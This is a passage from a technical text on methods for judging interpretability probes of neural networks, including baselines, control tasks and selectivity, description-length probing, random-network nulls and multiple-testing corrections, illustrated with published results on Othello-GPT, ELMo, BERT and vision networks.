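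Garg then applied the method to published results, including well-known experiments on Othello, a board game in which each move places a disc and flips the opponent's discs that it traps. Researchers had used probes to argue that Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves, represents the board. The floor here uses a record of which player placed a disc on each square, but ignores all flips. It predicts whether a square is black, white or empty with an accuracy of 0.80. A linear probe on the activations reaches 0.74, so the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the network keeps track of flips.

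The result changes when the probe predicts whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent. The floor is almost the same, at 0.81, but the linear probe reaches 0.99. The activations therefore encode the flips, but in a form that depends on whose turn it is. A probe that converts "mine" to "black" has to reverse its answer after every move, which a weighted sum cannot do. In conditional probing, adding the activations to the record of placed discs raises accuracy by 0.18 for the relative labels and not at all for black and white.

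The method also separated two results on geography. Gurnee and Tegmark had used linear probes to predict the coordinates of places from the activations for their names. Garg computed the floor from short strings of letters in the names:

| Places | Floor, R² | Probe on Llama-2-7B, R² | Probe on Llama-2-70B, R² | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70% and 77% |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17% and 4% |

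Spelling alone predicts world locations surprisingly well, but the probes do far better. They have no such advantage in New York, where names often contain a borough or a number. The larger model's probe scored 0.36 there, within the spelling baseline's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37). Gurnee and Tegmark's own test is consistent with this, since their probes did only slightly better than chance on boroughs left out of training.

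An obvious objection is that the result depends on the floor, and researchers choose the floor. A weak floor makes almost any probe look good. Garg accepts this and recommends that researchers fix the floor before they see the probe's score. Where no single choice is natural, they should report a series of nested floors, each of which adds inputs to the one before. For the linear probes on Othello-GPT, the series runs as follows:

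| Inputs to the floor | Floor accuracy | Share covered, black or white | Share covered, mine or theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 33% | 96% |
| Also the most recent moves | 0.66 | 24% | 96% |
| Also who placed each disc | 0.80 to 0.81 | −30% | 92% |

The finding for the relative labels holds against every baseline, but the finding for black and white holds only against the weaker ones. A richer baseline that predicted some of the flips would further lower the values in both columns.

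For a probe that predicts word position, a similar series of baselines could start with token position, then add the current token, then the words on either side. The series has to stop before a baseline can use the whole input perfectly, because that baseline would reach the highest possible score and no probe could beat it. Readers can't tell from the series where it should stop, but they can see which inputs would be enough to explain the probe's score.

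## Using control tasks and selectivity to judge a probe

A floor shows how much of a probe's score simple inputs can explain. The probe itself may also raise the score by learning to work out the property from other information in the activations. Suppose a network's activations identify the current word but contain nothing else about its part of speech. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe memorising that "walk" is a verb. With enough labelled text, a probe can do this and then tag new occurrences of "walk" correctly.

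In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. They proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself.

### Fixed random labels for words

Their main example was part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. The construction has four steps:

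1. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, draw a random tag, using the same frequencies as the real tags.
2. Label every occurrence of the word with that tag, whatever the context.
3. Train the same kind of probe, with the same settings, on these labels, and test it on held-out sentences.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

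In the control task, "walk" might always be labelled a preposition. Nothing about English determines that label, so the probe has to identify the word and recall its label from training. The label is the same every time the word appears, so what the probe memorises also works on held-out sentences. If each occurrence had its own random label, memorising the training labels wouldn't help on those sentences, and even a very flexible probe would score at chance. The highest possible accuracy on the control task is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

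Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the first LSTM layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random ones. Its small advantage on real tags may therefore come from its greater capacity to memorise. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units removed much of that capacity but barely reduced accuracy on real tags.

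Hewitt and Liang also raised selectivity for part of speech by cutting the training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and then 400. The real task evidently needed fewer examples than the random one. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, helped too, but only at some strengths, which a researcher has to find by trial. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably help.

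A less selective probe may sometimes be the better choice. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. In the control task, each word type pointed to itself, the first word or the last word, chosen at random. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. The simplest probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but scored only 89.0% on the real task. The activations may contain information about grammar that the simplest probe cannot extract, so Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher may prefer the more flexible one.

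### Why the standard control does not suit position

Part of speech depends largely on the word, so a probe can often predict it by memorising words. Memorising words would not be enough to predict word position. In "The cat saw the unhappy dog", for example, "the" occurs at positions 1 and 4, so a probe that only recognised "the" could not tell the two apart.

If a researcher gave every word type a fixed random position anyway, the resulting selectivity would be misleading. Suppose one layer contains the exact position but no information about the current word, while another contains both. A probe could read position equally well from either layer, but it would fail the control task on the first and succeed on the second. Selectivity would therefore be high for the first layer and near zero for the second, and the difference would reflect only how well each layer preserves the word. Belinkov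 noted a related limit, that it is unclear how to extend these control tasks to properties of whole sentences, such as length.

Shuffling the target values among all the examples does not solve the problem. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge, did this ten times for each task and reported results for numerical targets as

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the shuffled task)

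The ratio is a convenient substitute for selectivity when the target is a number, but with squared errors and a well-regularised probe, it gives no information about the probe's capacity. Shuffled values follow no rule that the probe could apply to new data, so the probe can do no better than guess the average, and the formula gives roughly the ordinary R².

### Controls for position, length and counts

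A useful control has a rule that the probe could learn and apply to new sequences, but an arbitrary link to the target. The right rule depends on the target:

| Target | Control labels | What a high control score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Position | One fixed random number for each position | The probe can tell positions apart without relying on their order |
| Sentence length, in ranges | One random range for each exact length | The probe can tell lengths apart without relying on their order |
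| Count of "the" | Running count of a random set of words, together about as common as "the" | The probe can assemble counts of arbitrary words |
| Bracket depth | The depths from another sequence of the same length | Position alone predicts depth |

If the position control has 20 positions and a unit rises by the same amount at every step, a linear probe on that unit has an R² of 1 for the real positions. For positions in a random order, its expected R² is 1/19, or about 0.05. If the layer instead has 20 units, each active at a different single position, a linear probe can give each unit any weight, so its R² is 1 on both tasks and its selectivity is zero.

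Position is perfectly decodable in both cases, because a probe cannot solve the scrambled task without identifying the position. High selectivity here shows that the activations arrange positions in order along a line, as a counter would. It doesn't rule out drift, which also produces such a line. The control is useless for a classifier that treats every position as a separate class, because shuffling the class names doesn't change how hard the task is.

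The control for "the" is closer to Hewitt and Liang's original idea. Suppose that the count of "the" and the count of the random words each have a correlation of 0.90 with position and are otherwise unrelated. A probe that uses only position has an R² of 0.81 for both, so its selectivity is zero. If the layer contains an exact count of "the" as well as position, R² rises to 1 for "the" and stays at 0.81 for the random words, so selectivity is 0.19.

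This control also detects the kind of drift that lets a regression recover the count of every symbol from an untrained network. The regression would then do equally well on the real count and on any random one, so selectivity would be zero. This would correctly indicate that the network is not specialized for the real count, even though the count is decodable.

Random sets work best with a large vocabulary. With two kinds of bracket, there are only six ways to give +1 to two of the four symbols and −1 to the others. One of these gives the true depth and another gives its negative.

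*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) applies the control in the last row of the table to depth. Jiang trained small networks of several designs to report the depth of bracket strings, capped at 10, and then fitted control probes after swapping whole series of depth labels between strings. Swapping preserves how common each depth is at each position and how depth changes from one step to the next, and removes only the link between a string and its own labels.

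The control probes averaged between 24.15% and 24.32% accuracy, almost exactly the 24.23% achievable from position alone, while probes on the real labels reached 100%. Using random guessing among the 11 depths (9.1%) as the baseline would have overstated the probes' success by including information that position already supplies. The same exchange of labels cannot serve as a control for a probe of position, because every string has the position labels 1, 2, 3 and so on, so exchanging them changes nothing.

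### Position controls for chain-of-thought states

Position can also inflate the score of a probe for another property. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied the activations of language models as the models wrote out intermediate steps before an answer. They copied the activations from each step token into a second run, in which the model was told to answer immediately. They labelled the activations "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" if it did not. They then trained linear probes to predict this label.

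Activations from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore score well by estimating how far along the chain it was. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls to measure this:

- The *origin control* gives all activations at the same position one fixed random label. Position takes the role that word type had for Hewitt and Liang.
- The *within-position control* shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, but which questions succeed there becomes random.

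They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen recovering example above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the averages over 25 reasoning tasks, with every question held out from the probe that scored it:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
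| Selectivity, origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity, within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The two selectivities differ because the controls have different ceilings. A probe given the exact position could score 1 on the origin control. On the within-position control, it could only predict each position's success rate, so it would score much lower. The values in the last row are larger because that control is harder to score well on, so they are not stronger evidence.

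The within-position control is the one that tests whether a probe merely used position. Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, one per task and model. The weakest probe, for Qwen on questions about causes, had an AUROC of only 0.524, a within-position selectivity of 0.042 and an origin selectivity of −0.021. It detected almost nothing, which the average does not show.

Two doubts remain about the size of these figures. The control probes used the penalty chosen for the real probes, which may have suited the control labels poorly and lowered the control scores. A probe that detected easy questions would also pass the within-position control, because the shuffling breaks the link between difficulty and success.

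### The control score also depends on the representation

Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe could learn random labels. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this with a different kind of probe. They gave GPT-2 a sentence and a word from it, preceded by a series of trained vectors, and had the model itself output the label. Only the vectors changed during training. They compared this method with two ordinary probes, on both the trained model and a copy with random weights:

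| Probe | Real tags, trained | Control, trained | Real tags, random weights | Control, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prompt | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| Small neural network | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear | 89.56% | 48.75% | 38.84% | 35.76% |

On the trained model, the prompt has the lowest selectivity, at 19.80, compared with 40.81 for the linear probe. By that measure, the prompt learns the most by itself. But on the random model it learns hardly anything beyond always choosing the most common label, which would be right 12.58% of the time on real tags and 6.58% on the control. All three methods do worse on the control task when the weights are random, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe.

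The prompt is an unusual case because it changes the activations inside the model instead of reading them from outside. But the control accuracy of Hewitt and Liang's linear probes also varied with the layer. It was 75.7% on an untrained LSTM layer, 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. Probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate on real tags than probes on the first, 96.6% against 97.2%, but had higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes on the first layer were more accurate because they could identify the word more easily, not because that layer represented parts of speech better.

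Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing probes on the same activations. If it differs between two layers, the difference may come from the score on the real task, the control task or both, so researchers should report the scores for the two tasks separately.

### Learning the task or finding the information

Pimentel and colleagues made a more basic objection, based on their proposal that probing means estimating mutual information. On that view, a probe can succeed only if the activations contain information about the property, so it makes no sense to ask whether the activations encode the property or the probe has learned the task. The best probe gives the tightest estimate, so restricting the probe makes the estimate worse.

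They also object to the control task itself. An ambiguous word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. A lookup table could solve such a task without training any weights. If 3% of test words are new and the most common label covers 15% of them, the table's accuracy is 1 − 0.03 × 0.85, or about 97.5%. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though people have to memorise much of what they know about words.

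Pimentel and colleagues proposed changing the representation instead of the labels. A control function replaces the activations R with something simpler, c(R), such as a fixed vector for the current word. The gain is the information that this replacement loses about the property T:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

The true gain is never negative, because processing R cannot add information (the data-processing inequality). It equals the information that R adds to c(R), which conditional probing also estimates. For position, c(R) could be the vector for the current token alone, and the gain would measure what the network's state adds to the token's identity.

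The estimated gain can be negative in practice. When Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fixed word vectors on parts of speech in eleven languages, the gain was 0.16 bits in English and 0.27 in Korean, but it was negative in six languages, falling to −0.13 bits in Turkish. Since the true gain cannot be negative, the probes on BERT must have fallen further short of the ideal than those on the word vectors, so even researchers who accept the definition have to work with imperfect probes.

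Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original distinction by splitting a probe's loss, measured in bits, into three parts:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + shortfall

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activations, and the shortfall measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. A lower loss can come from a more informative representation or from a better-trained probe. But the shortfall is never negative, so good training can't make up for missing information. The formula supports Zhu and Rudzicz for comparing two representations with similar scores, and Pimentel and colleagues for deciding whether the information is present at all.

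Zhu and Rudzicz also concluded that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent when both use loss and perfect randomisation. Their experiments support this less well. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, selectivity and gain had rank correlations of 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call this strong agreement because the accuracy and loss versions of the same criterion correlated about as weakly. With correlations this low, selectivity and gain often rank a pair of probes differently.

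Whether a researcher studying position needs a control depends on the claim. A flexible probe with a good held-out score is enough to show that position is decodable. To show that the network holds position in a form that later layers could easily read, the researcher also needs a control, because the probe's capacity then matters.

### No agreed threshold

Researchers have not agreed how selective a probe has to be. Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the standard check in their 2026 survey, but they describe selectivity only as high or low. A common threshold would be hard to justify, because the scale changes with the task. A perfect probe and a control at chance give a selectivity of 0.5 when the score is AUROC, but would give more than 0.8 when it is accuracy over 45 tags. So the 0.284 for chain-of-thought activations and the 26.0 points for part of speech are not comparable.

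A control score also has estimation error. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) used probes to test whether language models had seen benchmark questions in training, and subtracted a baseline to account for differences in the questions' wording. When Braun recalculated the baseline with different random splits of the data, its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution used for the significance test. Including this variation raised the only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

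Drawing the control labels several times and reporting the spread guards against this error. This is particularly important for scrambled positions, because a random order of 20 positions can resemble the true order by chance. Across random orders, the correlation with the true order has a standard deviation of about 0.23.

### Measuring description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a score that includes the effort needed to reach a given accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the activations have a simple relation to the labels, a probe can learn it from a few examples and predict the remaining labels, so Alice needs to send few bits.

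In the *online code*, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without any help from a probe, at log₂ K bits for each label, where K is the number of possible labels. Both then train identical probes on that block, and Alice uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat this until Bob has all the labels. If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total length is

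L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁, given their activations)

The sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. Encoding a label takes 1 bit if the probe gives it a probability of 0.5, and 0.07 bits if the probability is 0.95.

For example, suppose Alice sends 800 labels that indicate which quarter of a sentence each token is in, so K is 4. On the real labels, the probe learns quickly. On control labels, it learns slowly but eventually does just as well:

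| Labels sent | Probability of the right label, real | Bits, real | Probability of the right label, control | Bits, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.25 | 200.0 | 0.25 | 200.0 |
| 101–200 | 0.80 | 32.2 | 0.30 | 173.7 |
| 201–400 | 0.90 | 30.4 | 0.50 | 200.0 |
| 401–800 | 0.95 | 29.6 | 0.95 | 29.6 |
| Total | | 292.2 | | 603.3 |

The final probes would show no difference, so selectivity would be zero. The control code is still about twice as long, because the probe needed more examples to learn the control labels. Sending all the labels without a probe would take 1,600 bits.

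Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 contains ELMo's initial word vectors:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Online code, real | Online code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbits | 717 kbits |

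At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on this layer. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of them, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

They checked the result with a *variational code*, which also counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. Its training removes unnecessary units from the probe, so researchers don't have to choose a small probe by hand the way Hewitt and Liang did. The hidden layers kept 33 to 75 units each for the real tags and 137 to 481 for the random ones.

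Description length also separated trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy did. In a second part-of-speech experiment, probes on ELMo's first layer were 97.8% accurate when ELMo was trained and 95.7% when the weights above the word vectors were random. The online code was 192 kbits long for the trained network and 294 kbits for the random one. For labelling phrases, the lengths were 570 and 1,081 kbits. The variational code gave one exception, on the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, where the code for the second layer was longer with trained weights (56.8 kbits) than with random ones (54.3 kbits).

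The method applies to position with two adjustments. The probe must output probabilities, so a researcher can either divide positions into classes or have the probe predict a distribution over numbers. The blocks should also contain whole sequences, as training and test sets should. A short code then means that position is easy to extract, though drift can also make it easy to extract.

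## Comparing against untrained networks and other null cases

Control tasks change the labels but not the network, so they cannot show whether training produced the signal. To test this, researchers probe an untrained baseline, which is the same architecture with random weights. Its score shows how much of the signal comes from the input and the architecture, and the difference between the trained and untrained scores estimates how much training added. The untrained score is often well above chance, as the results for sentence length showed.

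### Untrained LSTMs on tagging tasks

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared untrained LSTMs with LSTMs trained on four tasks, including translation and language modelling (predicting the next word). Their probes were small neural networks that predicted either parts of speech (45 tags) or "supertags", 1,327 finer labels that describe how a word can combine with the words around it. They trained the probes on all their tagged data, then on 10% of it, then on 1%.

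These accuracies are for the first LSTM layer. The language model was trained on 63 million sentences in both directions. The last column gives the accuracy of always choosing a word's most common tag.

| Probe data | Language model | Untrained LSTM | Most common tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, 100% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 89.9% |
| Parts of speech, 10% | 96.0% | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| Parts of speech, 1% | 94.8% | 74.5% | 81.8% |
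| Supertags, 100% | 93.0% | 85.4% | 71.6% |
| Supertags, 10% | 90.1% | 77.0% | 68.3% |
| Supertags, 1% | 83.9% | 60.9% | 62.3% |

When the probe is trained on all the data, training the LSTM seems to add only 3 points to the probe's accuracy on parts of speech. When the probe is trained on 1% of the data, training the LSTM adds 20 points, and a probe on the untrained LSTM does worse than a rule that ignores context.

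Zhang and Bowman suspected that probes with plenty of data were memorising which tags went with which combinations of neighbouring words. They tested this by training probes to name a nearby word, out of about 1,000 candidates, from the LSTM's hidden state at a single word. The untrained LSTMs did better at this than every trained one. So the language model's advantage in tagging can't come from preserving the neighbouring words better, the alternative explanation Kunz and Kuhlmann raised for trained networks in general.

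The amount of probe data can reverse the comparison between trained and untrained networks. An LSTM trained to reproduce its input scored lower than the untrained network on parts of speech when the probe used all the data (91.8%), but higher when it used 1% of the data (80.1%). Researchers who study position should therefore compare the two networks at several sizes of the probe's training set. When the inputs contain only a few kinds of symbol, a regression with enough data can recover position from an untrained network almost perfectly, so training the network can hardly improve the score.

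An untrained baseline also helps interpret differences between layers. In most of the trained networks, the first layer gave better part-of-speech scores than the second. The untrained LSTMs showed the same pattern, with 93.7% in the first layer and 90.5% in the second, so stacking LSTM layers may be enough to produce it even without training.

Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (*Analyzing analytical methods*, 2020) found that the effect of training also depends on which activations the probe receives. One of their speech models used four GRU layers to match spoken captions with images. Training made only a minor difference when probes had to identify phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, from single time steps. It made a clearer difference when the probes received activations pooled over a whole utterance. Several earlier studies had reported phoneme probes on trained speech models without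 a random baseline.

### A test against 100 random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions shown, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a BERT model whose weights were all random. The researchers ran the model on 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and summarised each layer by its principal components, the directions in which its activations varied most. Several components correlated with whether the review was positive or negative at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted this label better than chance.

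A correction for the number of tests would remove the individual correlations. The harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than a random network produces. For these, the paper proposes the following test:

1. Fit the probe to the trained network and record its score, T.
2. Draw new random weights B times, refit the probe each time, and record the score.
3. Compute p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1).

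If training made no difference, the trained network would be like one more random network, equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself. With 100 random networks, if three match or beat the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. With only 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The test takes fairly little compute because the random networks need no training.

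The researchers applied the test to three properties and got three different outcomes:

| Property | Network | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | BERT | Every layer much better | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech | BERT | Much better | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Coordinates of a place | Pythia-160M | Much better, even from the embeddings | Final layers significantly better |

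With 1,000 sentences, these probes did not find significantly more information about sentiment in trained BERT than in random networks, although the later layers showed an upward trend. This does not show that trained BERT lacks such information. The paper similarly warns that much part-of-speech information is already available from the words and survives a pass through random layers.

For coordinates, the researchers randomised only the transformer blocks and kept Pythia's trained embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random blocks lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones. The improvement was about 25 times the standard deviation among the random networks, which all scored nearly the same. The test also doesn't rule out spelling as an explanation, since Garg's spelling baseline scored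 higher on world places than Pythia's embeddings did.

### Place and number in untrained vision networks

Claims about single units need the same comparison. Neuroscientists call a neuron a place cell if it fires mainly when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. When networks trained only to recognise objects process views from 289 locations in a simulated room, many of their units meet the usual criteria for place cells. Networks with random weights also contain such units. In the trained networks, removing the most place-like units made a linear prediction of location no worse than removing units chosen at random did.

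Nearby locations give similar views, so a unit that responds to almost any feature of the view will tend to respond in one region. A recurrent network's states at neighbouring time steps are also similar, so a unit that is most active around position 7 is, by itself, weak evidence that the network learned to encode position.

Researchers have had a longer dispute over units that respond most strongly to a particular number of objects. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) shuffled the filter weights within each convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. This destroys what the network learned but keeps the same weight values. When they then showed it patterns of 1 to 30 dots, some units were still tuned to particular numbers.

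*Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes the proposed mechanism, in which a tuned unit can result from summing units whose activity rises with number and units whose activity falls. If the rising part levels off while the falling part continues, the sum peaks at an intermediate number. The same can happen with position. For example, two leaky units might keep 0.5 and 0.95 of their old values at each step, with each scaled so that its average levels off at 1. Subtracting the slow unit from the fast one gives a difference that rises until step 4 and then falls, so a unit that computed this difference would appear tuned to the fourth position without any training.

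*On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) disputes the evidence for number-selective units in trained networks as well. An influential earlier study had tested 37,632 units with only seven images for each combination of number and image type. With 20 images per combination, the share of selective units fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. With few enough images, the same analysis found selective units in a random network.

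Larger samples normally reveal more effects, but here they left fewer selective units, probably because the criterion also required a unit to show no significant effect of image type, such as the size of the dots. Small samples easily miss such an effect, so units that have one still pass. A researcher could make the same mistake with position by calling a unit a pure position unit because a small sample showed no significant effect of the word.

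*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* confirmed that an untrained network contains number-selective units, about a third of them tuned to images with no dots. But the units' preferred numbers clustered at the two ends of the range, while real neurons cover the middle more evenly. This clustering suggests that the activity of many of these units just rose or fell with number. Their average responses were also more variable than in the trained network. Counting only how many units pass a test for number selectivity would not have revealed these differences between the trained and untrained networks.

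Harder inputs can also reveal a difference between trained and untrained networks. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026), an untrained AlexNet supported number comparisons with 79.5% to 84.7% accuracy under varied conditions, where guessing gives 50%. Training on photographs added only 0.9 to 6.4 points. The two networks differed more clearly when the task was to compare proportions and the quantity cues in the images conflicted. For a running count, this suggests comparing trained and untrained networks on sequences where position doesn't predict the count, because drift may give both networks a high score on ordinary sequences.

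### Which null answers which question

Random weights are one way to construct a null distribution, the scores that a method gives when the claimed relation is absent. Each way keeps some features of the real analysis and destroys others, so a result that beats one null may not beat another:

| Null | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled among examples | The activations and how common each label is | Is there any relation between activations and labels? |
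| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the inputs | Did training add anything? |
| Random weights in some layers | The trained weights elsewhere | Did training those layers add anything? |
| Time-shifted or substitute sequences | The slow changes in both series | Do the two series match, or do both merely change slowly? |
| Labels permuted as whole sequences | The order of labels within each sequence | Do the activations reflect their own sequence's labels? |

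*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests comparing against partly trained copies of the network, which can show when a signal appears during training, and against random rotations of the activations. A rotation replaces each unit with a mixture of all the units. This has no effect on a linear regression on the whole layer, with or without a ridge penalty, because the weights can rotate in the same way, but it does change single-unit scores. Rotations are therefore useful for testing a claim such as "unit 109 tracks position". If many random mixtures track position as well as unit 109 does, the signal is spread across the layer and unit 109 is not special.

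Partial randomisation could also address a weakness of fully random recurrent networks, which may forget too quickly to show the drift seen in a trained one. A researcher could keep an LSTM's trained forget gates and randomise the weights that compute its candidate values. The copy would have roughly the trained network's memory without its learned way of adding to the cell state. The forget gates depend on the previous hidden state, which would change, so the researcher would have to check that the gates stay about as open as before.

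### Nulls for slowly changing signals

Shuffling labels among individual tokens gives a poor null distribution for a slowly changing signal, because the shuffled labels no longer change slowly. In the earlier example, where 1,000 slowly changing tokens were equivalent to only about 51 independent ones, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.14. With shuffled labels the standard deviation is only about 0.03, so roughly two-thirds of unrelated units would pass a test that only 5% of them should pass.

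In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) recorded neurons in 139 mice as each mouse turned a wheel to move a picture from the left or right of a screen to the centre. The recordings drifted over time, partly because the probes moved in the brain, and the picture appeared more often on one side for 20 to 100 trials at a time. A neuron whose recording drifted could therefore appear to follow the side of the picture.

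The researchers kept the recorded activity and replaced the variable they were trying to predict. They constructed the replacement differently for different variables:

- For the side of the picture, they generated new series of trials, typically 200, with the rules that had produced the real one. The mouse never saw these trials, so any success in predicting them had to come from something like drift.
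- For the mouse's choices and rewards, they did not know the generating rules, so they fitted a model of the mouse's behaviour to each session and simulated new choices from it.
- For the speed of the wheel, they had no good model, so they borrowed stretches of trials from other sessions.

They then analysed each substitute in the same way as the real variable and compared the scores. Wheel speed follows a similar course in every trial, so the substitute speeds were also fairly easy to predict. This made the results for speed less significant than their raw scores suggested, but speed still passed the significance test in 163 of 201 brain regions.

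For body movements seen on video, Meshulam and colleagues used a time shift. They trimmed 20 samples from each end of the recordings and correlated the neural activity with the movement at the true alignment. They then slid one series along the other and recomputed the correlation at each shift, for 41 alignments in all. A neuron passed if its squared correlation at the true alignment was in the top 5%, meaning one of the two highest.

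Researchers often know exactly how they generated a network's inputs, so they can easily produce substitute values for a property. Jiang built such a null by exchanging depth labels between bracket strings. For the count of "the", researchers can take the counts from another text of the same kind. For sentence length, they can permute the lengths among sentences and give every token in a sentence the same new value.

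These substitutes, like Jiang's exchange, do not work for position counted from the start of a sequence. A time shift fails too, because shifting by five steps turns positions 1, 2, 3 into 6, 7, 8, which correlate with the unit exactly as before. The comparison needs either another network or a target that varies between sequences, such as position within a line, since newlines fall in different places in different texts.

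### Testing 1,000 units

Suppose a researcher tests each of 1,000 units at p < 0.05, and none is related to the target. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so on average 50 will pass. If the tests are independent, the chance that no unit passes is 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²³.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 / 1,000 = 0.00005

The chance of even one false positive among the 1,000 units is then at most 5%, whether or not the units are correlated with one another. But weak signals become harder to detect. With 1,000 independent tokens, the correlation required for significance rises from 0.06 to about 0.13. If the sample is equivalent to only 51 independent tokens, it rises from 0.28 to about 0.54.

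The Holm–Bonferroni method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/1,000, the next with 0.05/999, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results. It sorts the m p-values and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most k × q/m, where q is the share the researcher will accept. With 1,000 units and q = 0.05, a researcher could report 200 units if the 200th smallest p-value were at most 0.01, and would expect no more than about 10 of them to be false positives. Meshulam and colleagues used this method across their 201 regions with q = 0.01.

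Testing each unit separately against random networks requires many random networks. With B of them, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so reaching 0.00005 takes 19,999. A researcher can instead record only the best unit's R² in each random network and compare the trained network's best unit with those values. This is a single test, so 20 random networks are enough, and it also accounts for the luck in picking the best of 1,000 units.

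Correcting for multiple tests does not rule out correlations caused by drift. In the earlier example, a drifting unit had an R² of 0.22 with position over 20 steps. That is a correlation of 0.47, which passes any of these thresholds with a few hundred sequences. The correlation is real, so no significance test will rule it out, and only a suitable null can show that training was not needed to produce it.

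Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, studied 25 language models with a probe whose direction is the difference between the average activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For each comparison, they fitted the probe 100 times, usually to 1,600 randomly chosen sentences, and fitted null probes in the same way after shuffling the labels. They counted a probe as successful if its accuracy was on average at least 5% higher than that of the null probes and the difference was significant in a t-test with the Holm–Bonferroni correction.

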